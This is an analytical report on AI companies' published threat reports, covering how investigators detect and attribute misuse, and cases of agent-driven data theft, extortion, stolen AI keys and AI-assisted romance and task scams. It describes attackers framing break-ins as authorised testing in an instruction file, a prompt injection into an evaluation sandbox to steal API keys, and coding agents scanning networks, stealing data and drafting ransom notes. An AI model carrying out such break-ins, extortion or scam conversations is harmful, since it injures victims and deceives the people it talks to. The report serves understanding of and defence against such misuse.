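# AI Developers' Threat Reports on Fraud, Data Theft and Extortion

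## What the reports are and how a case gets into one

A threat report is a company's published account of misuse that it says it found and stopped. The companies covered here make or sell large AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models alongside its own security products. Their reports describe people who used such models for fraud, break-ins, extortion, espionage or propaganda. Much of the text consists of case reports, each about one "threat actor", the industry's term for a person or group that investigators treat as a single source of malicious activity. The investigators describe who the actor seems to be, what the actor used the model for and, as far as they can tell, what damage followed.

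The practice comes from computer security, where firms have long kept files on the groups behind attacks, given each group a name and published what they learned so that other defenders could recognise the same people. Each firm chooses its own names, so one group can have several. For example, the Russian military hackers whom Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard are also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear.

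On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft extended this practice to chatbots, OpenAI in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* and Microsoft in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. Microsoft's analysts were tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs (criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key). They gave OpenAI leads drawn from activity on infrastructure they had already tied to known groups. OpenAI then closed the accounts of five actors: two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

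The investigators behind that first disclosure started from a list of known hackers, so they could hardly have found a scammer whom no security firm had on file, and they found none. The five groups in the disclosure had mostly looked up public information, translated texts and fixed code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only "limited, incremental" help beyond what other tools already offered. OpenAI began to publish on scam networks about a year later, according to its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*.

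In the 2024 post, Microsoft also promised to tell other AI providers when it saw a threat actor using their services. It proposed nine labels for the ways attackers use language models, such as reconnaissance, scripting and help with deceptive messages. The labels were meant for the catalogues of attack techniques that MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains for the security industry.

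### From the first signal to publication

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) calls AI investigations "an evolving discipline", but the same steps recur from case to case. Nearly all of them appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026), a report on a network in Cambodia.

Something first has to draw attention to an account. It may be a tip from outside or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and can flag a conversation that resembles fraud or malware development. In the July case, the tip came from WhatsApp, the messaging service some of the scammers used to talk to their targets. OpenAI did not disclose what the tip contained. The companies often leave this step out. In its February 2026 report, for example, OpenAI began its descriptions of two other Cambodian networks with the ban and never mentioned what first raised suspicion.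 Readers therefore cannot tell how many cases the companies detected themselves and how many they learned about from others.

Investigators then review the account's activity. An account is a user's registration with the provider, and it can include an email address, times of use and a record of conversations. Businesses and programmers often use a model through an API, a connection between their software and the model. This requires an API key, a secret code that gives the software access to the model and is used to bill the key's owner. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that its staff use the company's own models to pursue leads and analyse suspects' behaviour.

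Investigators have to use judgement when they read requests, because a single request seldom reveals wrongdoing. In its March 2026 study of attackers' use of AI, Microsoft pointed out that people working remote jobs under false identities ask for help with workplace emails much as ordinary employees do. Investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests, and then across many accounts.

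Linking accounts can show that a suspicious user is part of a network. The evidence for a link may come from outside the platform. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an October 2025 case study on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware), describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that, according to other reports, had also sent phishing messages. API keys make linking harder because the person who pays for a key may be a victim whose key was stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who worked for roughly three weeks on a stolen key.

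Investigators also look beyond their own records and do open-source research, using websites, social media, company registers and the press. For the July case, OpenAI drew on public reporting about scam compounds around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. In an earlier case, its staff checked whether supposed law firms had licences and whether their street addresses existed.

Such checks matter because criminals and propagandists also lie to their own side. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation whose staff wrote progress reports with ChatGPT. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed, but one claim held up, since a Peruvian outlet had reported a school event of the kind they described,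 according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The chat logs alone would not have shown which claims were true.

The next step is attribution, which means judging who is behind the activity, often from ordinary clues. OpenAI placed one group in mainland China partly because its members kept mainland office hours and wrote in simplified Chinese characters, although they posed as a company in Hong Kong, where people typically write traditional ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on Russian-speaking malware developers, tied accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. Working hours and language can suggest a country, but they are weak evidence of who employs the actor, and a careful actor can fake them.

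Investigators used to take a technically sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state group. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team. Anthropic gives the groups it tracks GTG numbers, short for Generative Threat Group. Each number marks activity that investigators attribute to one actor or a set of related actors, without committing them to a name or nationality. In the July case, OpenAI named a country and a probable district, but no gang or individual.

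The company then bans the accounts tied to the actor or takes a milder measure. Anthropic's usage policy also allows warnings, slower access and suspension, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. In July OpenAI banned the network's accounts and took further steps, which it did not describe, to make a return harder. Banned actors sometimes do return, and a ban at one company does not stop them from using another's models. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an influence operation of likely Russian origin that had come back and seemed to be writing its video prompts in ChatGPT for use in other companies' models.

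That is one reason companies share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as domains or file fingerprints, that help others recognise an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) places AI companies between "upstream" partners such as web hosts, whose services an actor needs beforehand, and "downstream" partners such as social media platforms, where the actor's output ends up. OpenAI sent its indicators from the July case to industry partners and the authorities.

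A company decides separately which of the cases it finds to publish, and it need not publish most of them. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Microsoft in 2024 likewise chose a sample that it thought would best illustrate attackers' techniques. A published case is therefore decent evidence that something happened at least once, but very poor evidence of how often it happens.

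Investigators writing up a case also have to estimate what the AI contributed. Anthropic calls this uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Uplift is difficult to estimate because investigators see only the attack that took place with Claude and must imagine the one without it.

### "Likely" and "high confidence"

The cautious vocabulary in threat reports comes from intelligence work, which uses two separate scales. Words such as "likely" and "very likely" express how probable a statement is, while "high confidence" means that the evidence behind a judgement is good, for example because it comes from several independent sources. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is merely likely, just as a well-tested weather model can give a reliable 60% chance of rain.

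OpenAI used the first scale in its July case, saying the accounts "very likely" originated in Cambodia and were "likely" operating in or around Poipet. The weaker word suits the narrower claim, because a network can be in Cambodia without being in Poipet. But OpenAI attached no percentages to either word, and readers have no reason to assume that "likely" means the same in its reports as in Google's. The second scale appears in Google's November 2026 report, which contains at least one high-confidence estimate, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

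Other stock phrases are weaker than they sound. "Consistent with" means that the evidence fits an explanation, but it may fit others equally well. When OpenAI writes that activity "overlapped" with a group that another firm tracks, it has found common features but does not claim that the two are the same. Claims about damage can be just as tentative. In the July case, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' own messages that they "may have" dealt with hundreds of targets, and it could not verify the losses those messages mentioned.

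### What each company can see

OpenAI and Anthropic have the closest view of what people ask their models to do, but they see little else. When a scammer drafts a message in ChatGPT, OpenAI has the draft, and it may also have the victim's replies if the scammer pastes them in for translation, but it does not see the bank transfer. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in February 2026, when it wrote that its main evidence about one network was the scammers' own inputs.

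Providers can see more of an attack when the attacker uses a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code and commands itself, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. If the agent carries out a break-in, part of the break-in passes through the provider's systems. Anthropic could therefore describe commands that ran on victims' machines and data that left them, which is much stronger evidence than a request for advice. The evidence ends if the attacker switches to another company's model, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and whose use no provider can see.

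Google can see some misuse beyond its own models. Besides keeping records of Gemini, it has a Threat Intelligence Group that studies malware and tracks hackers, and it owns Mandiant, a firm that victims call in after a break-in. The 16 November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) therefore covers misuse of both Gemini and tools that Google does not make. According to NTN24, its findings include an automated attack program that analysts found on an exposed test server, along with data stolen from victims. The program could call on several models, some of them running locally, so a single model provider would have seen only its own share of the traffic.

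Mandiant also sees cases from the victim's side. In 2026 its responders handled several in which criminals broke into a company's cloud systems to use its paid access to AI models. In some, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day. To the model provider, such use can look like a legitimate customer using the models more than usual.

Microsoft's strength is the email, login and device data it gets from customers of its security products. *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024) reports more than 2.5 billion automated detections a day. Microsoft often does not have the conversation with the model, so it infers the use of AI from the model's output. Its March 2026 study cited near-identical portraits on different applicants' CVs, and malware with emoji markers and chatty comments in the code. Such traces suggest that an AI tool helped, but they do not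 identify the tool, and honest programmers' code can contain the same marks. Microsoft depends on its collaboration with OpenAI for some of what it reports about activity inside ChatGPT.

These differences help explain why the companies can disagree. In March 2026 Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents in attacks, none at scale. Six months later Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations it described. Attackers' practices may well have changed between March and September, and Google's later findings support this. But Anthropic can also observe agents during an attack, while Microsoft mostly sees the aftermath, and Anthropic chose its cases for novelty. The reports don't give enough information to calculate how much each factor contributed to the difference.

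### The main reports

The table lists the main reports up to November 2026. The 8 September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) refers back to an edition from May.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Five state-linked hacking groups |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Influence and cyber operations |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Malicious uses of its models |
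| March 2025 | Anthropic | Misuse of Claude |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Ten cases, including scams and deceptive job schemes |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Misuse of Claude |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Scams, hacking and influence operations |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | A suspected state campaign with autonomous attacks |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Romance and recovery scams, influence operations |
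| March 2026 | Microsoft | Attackers' use of AI, especially North Korean remote workers |
| May 2026 | Google | Misuse of AI by attackers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | One scam network in Cambodia |
| September 2026 | Google | Misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Cases from seven areas of harm |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, as reported by CNA | Russian and Iranian influence operations |
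| November 2026 | Google | Attacks run by AI agents |

The dates given are publication dates, and the events are older. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors in it used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines of Claude, not the Fable or Mythos-class models, except in one case, which involved illicitly copying a model's abilities.

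## Data theft and extortion carried out with coding agents

Data extortion means demanding payment in return for not publishing or selling stolen data. It doesn't require encrypting anything, but it still takes a lot of work. The criminal has to get into a network, learn its layout, pick out the valuable files and write a credible threat. Coding agents can now do much of this work. The known cases differ in how much of it criminals delegated to agents, and in how much anyone outside the reporting company has confirmed.

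### GTG-2002, from the first scan to the demand

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then threatened to expose it. Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) repeated the figure without "potentially". The qualifier matters because "affected" could mean scanned, broken into or sent a ransom demand, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 received a demand.

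The actor began by writing a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code uses as context for every request. The file set out the actor's preferred methods and targets, and described the work as authorised security testing. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report weaknesses, so the individual steps of an attack can look much the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to it.

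Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which employees reach a company's network from outside, and sorted the possible entry points by country and technology. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, so the actor seems to have attacked whichever organizations had weak gateways. Once the actor was inside a network, the agent looked for the most important servers, collected passwords and advised on how to gain further access. It also disguised the actor's hacking tools as ordinary software and supplied new disguises when the first ones failed.

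Claude Code then extracted and organised stolen records from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, among others. These included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled documents. Extortionists need stolen data sorted in this way to estimate how much the owner would pay to keep it secret.

The agent also analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand. It drafted ransom notes with exact financial figures, staff numbers and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. It wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. Anthropic says in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

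Anthropic concluded at the time that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in the GTG-2002 case. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a suspected state operation, it wrote that humans in GTG-2002 had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The two descriptions are compatible. The actor wanted money, chose extortion and wrote the instructions, while Claude worked out how to enter a given network, which files to take and how much to ask for. But the later description fits the facts better, because the actor had already made the main strategic decisions by choosing the crime, the methods and the kind of victim.

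Anthropic also printed documents that it labels "simulated": the instruction file, a summary of a Claude Code session, an analysis of one victim with a profit plan, and a ransom note. Bracketed descriptions replace much of the text, and Anthropic does not explain whether its staff edited real files from the attack or wrote new ones to resemble them. There is good reason not to print a real ransom note, which could identify the victim, but the wording and spelling mistakes in this one may not be the criminal's and are not reliable evidence about them. The same uncertainty applies to the session summary, which lists the actor's requests, including one to turn access into money and one to move on to the next victim. If the summary were genuine, it would be the most direct evidence in the report that a person set the goal.

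Anthropic names no victim and does not say whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts, began work on a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with partners. The evidence for the case comes from Anthropic's own records. The Japan Times article relied on Anthropic's account and does not independently confirm it.

Anthropic calls this way of working "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The operator gives the agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and lets it study the system, write and run scripts, summarise the results and try again until it succeeds. Anthropic says the operator very often doesn't directly understand the network under attack.

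### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a hacking collective that steals data on a large scale and threatens to leak it. It was already very good at this before the events that Anthropic describes. According to *Tag Archives*, a collection of reports on the group by the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers took more than a billion records from customers of the software company Salesforce in 2025 by deceiving employees over the phone.

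In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts belonging to several clusters of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. The affiliates had their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic judged from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and scan them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The system tested the credentials it found and sent the working ones to a Telegram group in real time. A parallel system collected access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store their code. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with this operator began with credentials from these two systems.

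The figure of 1.8 million measures how widely the operator searched. Anthropic does not say how many working credentials the search produced or specify what Claude did in it, although it says in general that such actors used Claude to scan and exploit systems faster. The same operator ran a shop for stolen payment card records under a web address that imitated the French national police, and left one of the operation's servers and several passwords exposed. This carelessness is consistent with Anthropic's argument that one can no longer infer much about an attacker from the sophistication of an attack.

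Another affiliate broke into companies to reach their customers. After breaching one software provider, the affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customer organisations. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of Microsoft's cloud login service. A token is a temporary pass that a service issues after a login, so a thief with a valid one can often get in without the password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

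Anthropic gives shorter accounts of several other break-ins by the affiliates:

| Victim | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Technology provider | The actors took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment |
| Airline | They reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records |
| Energy company | They claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes |
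| Software vendor | They took data from thousands of the vendor's customer organisations |
| Enterprise software company | They went from first access to bulk theft within hours |

These claims differ in strength. Anthropic states that the attackers took data from the technology provider. For the airline, it reports only that they got into the systems, and the claim about car chargers comes from the criminals themselves. Anthropic gives the most detail about Claude's role in the attack on the software vendor with thousands of customers, where Claude helped the attacker understand the login systems and build tools for exporting data in bulk. The same attacker also claimed to have collected "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay people who report security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two firms that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

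In one case, an affiliate used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in only about three hours. But Anthropic doesn't compare this with what the same people could do without Claude, and thieves had reached many companies through one supplier before. In 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that hackers had stolen tokens from the chatbot maker Salesloft for hundreds of online services that its customers could connect to it, including OpenAI's. If AI made the difference in the later cases, it was probably by saving labour, since an agent can learn an unfamiliar system faster than most people can.

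Arrests linked to ShinyHunters have not confirmed Claude's part in the thefts. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 23-year-old on suspicion of helping the group. KrebsOnSecurity reported in October that authorities had detained a teenager from Amman suspected of leading it, and that the FBI had arrested the co-founder of a Canadian cybersecurity firm in the same investigation. KrebsOnSecurity's summaries of these arrests do not mention Claude or connect any suspect with GTG-50014.

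Anthropic's unnamed victims are also difficult to match with publicly known breaches. In May 2026, for example, extortionists threatened to leak data from nearly 9,000 educational institutions that used the platform Canvas. The case slightly resembles that of the software vendor with thousands of customers, but the resemblance doesn't show that they are the same breach. Press coverage doesn't settle the matter either. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives the figures for the stolen tokens and the three-hour takeover, but Anthropic is the source for both.

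### GTG-50020 and the move to AI companies

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, used a coding agent to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, and the asking price may differ greatly from the data's value or the victim's losses.

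The actor then targeted an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software. By feeding malicious instructions into the sandbox, the actor obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. The actor used these keys to run its attacks, so the vendor was paying for the computing power behind further attempts to break into its own systems. In a later campaign from the same infrastructure, the actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Anthropic does not say how many of these attacks worked.

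The actor's stated aim was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that more than a dozen different attempts all failed and that the actor never got into the company's own systems. Anthropic is in the best position to know this, but it is describing its own security and cites no outside check. It mentions no arrest and names no victims.

The case shows unusually clearly how the work was divided. The operator decided whom to attack and why, and left the choice of weakness to the agents. For each target, the operator kept a file that defined what to attack. Groups of agents then searched for weaknesses in parallel, tested whether the access they found worked, and added the results to a running report before moving to the next target. In another set-up, agents looked for vulnerabilities in web applications and exploited them without supervision.

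### Why criminals steal AI keys

Anthropic describes stolen AI credentials as "loot" that can be sold, "compute" that can power an attack and "cover" that can hide the attacker.

Some criminal groups now steal only access to AI models. They often sell it to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers, and the resellers use up one stolen key after another. Thieves can get many keys without breaking in, because the owners have left them in public code, websites or apps, like the passwords in the 1.8 million Android apps. A later section covers independent research on the forum trade in such keys.

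GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Another operation set up websites offering discounted access to several models and got visitors to install fake versions of popular tools, including Claude Code. The malware stayed on the victim's device and kept looking for new logins, so the thieves could regain access even after the victim reset a stolen account.

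Criminals also use stolen keys themselves, because agents that work in parallel for hours can run up large bills, which then go to the key's owner. Several ShinyHunters affiliates switched their attacks to victims' keys as soon as they found them. One was the attacker mentioned earlier, who worked for three weeks on a stolen key and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a nonprofit organisation that the group had already breached.

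A stolen key also makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. GTG-50029, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker switched between keys so that the malicious requests mixed with those of the real owners.

An account ban is much less precise when the attacker is using a stolen key. If Anthropic closes the account the key belongs to, it cuts off a paying customer and perhaps that customer's own product, while the thief moves on to another key. Cancelling only the key does less damage, but someone has to notice the theft first, and the malware on the victim's device may already have captured a replacement.

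Stolen keys also make it harder to identify the criminal, because the account details belong to the victim. Investigators have to tell the two users' activity apart by what each asks for and how each works. One criminal's use of five stolen keys may look like five small incidents, and dozens of unrelated people may be using a single key through a reseller. If a reseller like GTG-50021 sends its customers' requests to another model, Anthropic has no record of those requests, even though the criminals believe they are using Claude.

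### Storm-3168 and the seven-minute deletion

On 25 September 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of its main case of this kind, an attack on an organisation that used Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The investigators worked from the victim's cloud records. The attacker, which Microsoft calls Storm-3168, had obtained the credentials of two service principals, identities that let programs rather than people log in to cloud systems.

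Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker used one identity to map the victim's systems, with more than 300 successful operations over about 15.5 hours. The attacker used the other to attempt more than 150 operations within 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect more credentials. The main burst of destruction lasted about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which were deleted. Locks and deletion protection stopped some of the attempts.

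Microsoft judged this activity consistent with ransomware or extortion. But neither Biometric Update nor the French site Clubic mentions a ransom demand, so the motive is an inference.

The evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack is also indirect. Microsoft pointed to the timing of the operations, the overlapping use of login tokens and the way the tasks were split between them. These are signs of automation, but an ordinary script can also delete a hundred storage accounts in seven minutes. The attacker's mistakes are more suggestive because language models make similar errors, although so do people who write scripts in a hurry. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* recounts that the attacker asked for the keys to a storage account that did not exist, and that the mass deletions began immediately after that request failed. Attempts to delete databases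 failed because the requests used an unsupported version of Azure's interface.

An earlier attack by the same actor provides better evidence. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, calls the actor JADEPUFFER and described the earlier attack as the first documented extortion operation driven "end-to-end" by a language model. The attacker entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then attacked the victim's main database server. Sysdig found reasoning in ordinary language inside the attacker's code, along with a ranking of targets and retries that adapted to earlier failures, none of which appear in a conventional script.

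Expel, another security firm, pointed out in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person still directed the model. Expel thought this person looked distinctly unskilled. The attacker had given victims no Bitcoin address to pay and had kept no decryption keys, so payment could not have recovered the data. ITPro also noted in *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that the attack had needed a human in the loop. Sysdig's term "end-to-end" can fairly describe the break-in and the damage, but a person had chosen to launch the attack.

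The actor is better documented than GTG-2002 because Sysdig and Microsoft each analysed a different attack. How the Azure attack began is still unknown. An employee of the victim had posted one identity's secret in a public GitHub discussion, and the secret remained visible in the edit history after the employee changed the post. Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker had used it.

### The thefts from South Korean banks

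Confirmation from victims is stronger in South Korea, where a security firm rather than a model provider uncovered the use of AI. On 7 October 2026 the American company CrowdStrike reported on attacks against Korean financial institutions that had begun in late September. Its researchers traced the attacks to a single internet address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker had left files open to the public there, including written instructions for an agent. The files led the researchers to a second server with records of Claude Code sessions, so CrowdStrike could read some of what normally only a model provider sees.

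The attacker mainly used ARTEX, an open-source agent for testing network security that has to connect to a separate model, in this case chiefly DeepSeek v4.1-flash. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 "through Claude Code sessions". Claude Code is a program, and here it seems to have run on other companies' models at least some of the time. The attacker was widely reported to have asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but a record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Anthropic's model gave the answers, or that Anthropic had an account to ban.

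The banks themselves have confirmed thefts. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says about 25,000 customers were affected at Shinhan Bank and 119 at Kookmin Bank. Infosecurity Magazine adds 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank. Police opened an investigation, and the financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. At least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media, but CrowdStrike had not established how many organisations this attacker reached, so it would be a mistake to attribute all nine attacks to one person.

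CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the attacker's Chinese-language prompts and use of a Chinese-made tool, though anyone can download the tool. In one session, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong province, and CrowdStrike thought the details were likely the attacker's own. When reporters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

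### What people kept for themselves

In all of these cases where the goal is known, a person chose it. Anthropic said that people also selected the targets in its September 2026 cases, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Its report a year earlier, however, had listed targeting and monetisation among the decisions that AI made. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things as decisions. Claude could propose a price for stolen files, as it did for GTG-2002, and the actor could still decide whether to send the demand.

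Below that level, delegation varied widely. Some actors used Claude as a programming assistant and carried out the attack themselves. Others had it run commands on victims' machines but picked each target themselves. The most autonomous operations, including GTG-50014 and GTG-50020, ran against several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic warns against treating greater autonomy as greater harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

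These cases are therefore good evidence that a model will carry out a theft under some conditions, but they provide no evidence that a model will decide to commit one on its own initiative. A model that refuses to help can stop a theft that a person has chosen, but in its accounts of GTG-2002, GTG-50014 and GTG-50020, Anthropic does not say how often Claude refused.

None of the attacks in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique. The criminals used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive messages. Anthropic argues that AI makes small organisations worth robbing when they once weren't, because attacks take less labour for the same possible payoff. This is plausible, and if it is right, attacks on minor targets should increase. But a handful of cases chosen for their novelty cannot test the prediction, and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked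 spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic did not publish broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

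## Scams and romance fraud

Scammers talk victims into paying, without having to break into their systems as extortionists do. They need people to contact, a believable story and hours of conversation, often in a language they don't speak. Five OpenAI reports published between February 2025 and July 2026 describe groups that used ChatGPT for much of this conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic described a network of dating apps on which Claude handled most of the conversation.

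A romance scammer poses as a possible partner and then asks for money. An investment scammer persuades people to pay into a company or trading platform that does not exist. Many groups court the victim first and bring up the investment later, which is known as romance baiting or "pig butchering". In a task scam, someone looking for work gets an easy online job and sees their "earnings" grow on a screen, but has to pay a fee to withdraw them. The next section covers a different kind of job fraud, in which false applicants deceive employers.

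### Ping, zing and sting

In June 2025 OpenAI proposed dividing a scam into a "ping", a "zing" and a "sting". The ping is the first contact. In the zing, the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money or alarm about a supposed legal problem, because an emotional target is easier to manipulate. In the sting, the scammer takes the money. These labels loosely describe a familiar pattern, which OpenAI's February 2025 report had divided into six steps for a romance scam and eight for a task scam.

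The labels came from a task scam that OpenAI called "Wrong Number" and thought was probably run from Cambodia. The name refers to a text message the scammers sent to an apparently random set of British mobile numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, while the investigators found sellers charging less than $10 for a thousand. The scammers showed recruits their supposed earnings and paid some of them a small amount to build trust, then asked for deposits of up to several hundred dollars.

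OpenAI's fullest account of the stages of a scam is of "Date Bait", a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI exposed the operation in February 2026. The group behind it very likely worked from Cambodia. Some members typed requests into ChatGPT, while the group's own software used OpenAI's API.

For the ping, or first contact, scammers used ChatGPT to create a logo and write advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They then paid to run the ads on social media, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to target Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The ads linked to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.

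On Telegram, both people and software ran the scam. Receptionist characters made the conversation more romantic and sexually explicit, then invited the target to join one of two dating platforms, LoveCode or SexAction. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated notices congratulating invented customers on their prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a chosen woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

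OpenAI counts these payments as part of the zing, so a victim could have been paying for some time before the sting. For the sting, the scammers invented a final, larger fee, which they called the "kill". In one letter they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an error in LoveCode's data, and promised a bonus in return. OpenAI's caption gives the sum as $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200. Messages the scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggest that they blocked each victim once he had sent as much as they thought he could, and marked the case closed.

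The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run the office. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed the accounts and gave advice on updating the website. It also produced daily reports that listed the victims, the staff assigned to each and the scammers' own estimates of how much they would take. The group had departments for lead generation, reception and supervision, much like a sales company. People decided whom to target, how much to demand and when to drop a victim.

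### Translation, characters and office work

Few of the groups in OpenAI's other cases automated as much. Scammers' requests were mostly simple, and they asked above all for translation. The romance-baiting network of February 2025 mainly used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. A separate group, which ran a task scam with fake reviews, translated between Urdu and English. The Wrong Number scammers worked in languages including German, Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They typically translated a target's message into Chinese, wrote an answer and translated it back.

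A language model can adjust the tone of a message as well as translate it. Translation alone is a modest advance, since free translation software existed long before ChatGPT. The romance baiters sometimes asked the model to reply as a flirty young woman and gave it her education, job and hobbies, usually adding that she dabbled in online investment. They took at least some of the profile pictures from real models or influencers. Their targets were typically men over 40, often in the medical professions, and the scammers liked to approach them by commenting on their posts about golf, some of which were months or years old.

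The fake-review group used two characters. A "recruiter" advertised remote work that paid, for example, $300 a day for a few hours. A "mentor" then claimed to represent a luxury brand and trained the target to submit 25 to 35 five-star reviews a day. The scammers had built websites that imitated real luxury brands and occasionally used ChatGPT to proofread the text. When a target balked at paying an "activation fee", the mentor became more aggressive and suggested borrowing from friends or family.

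By autumn 2025 some scam groups were scripting conversations among several invented people. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One of the Cambodian groups sent text messages inviting Americans to join WhatsApp groups about investment. There, the scammers posed as about half a dozen people discussing their trades, one of them an "expert" and the others investors with varying degrees of confidence. They had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

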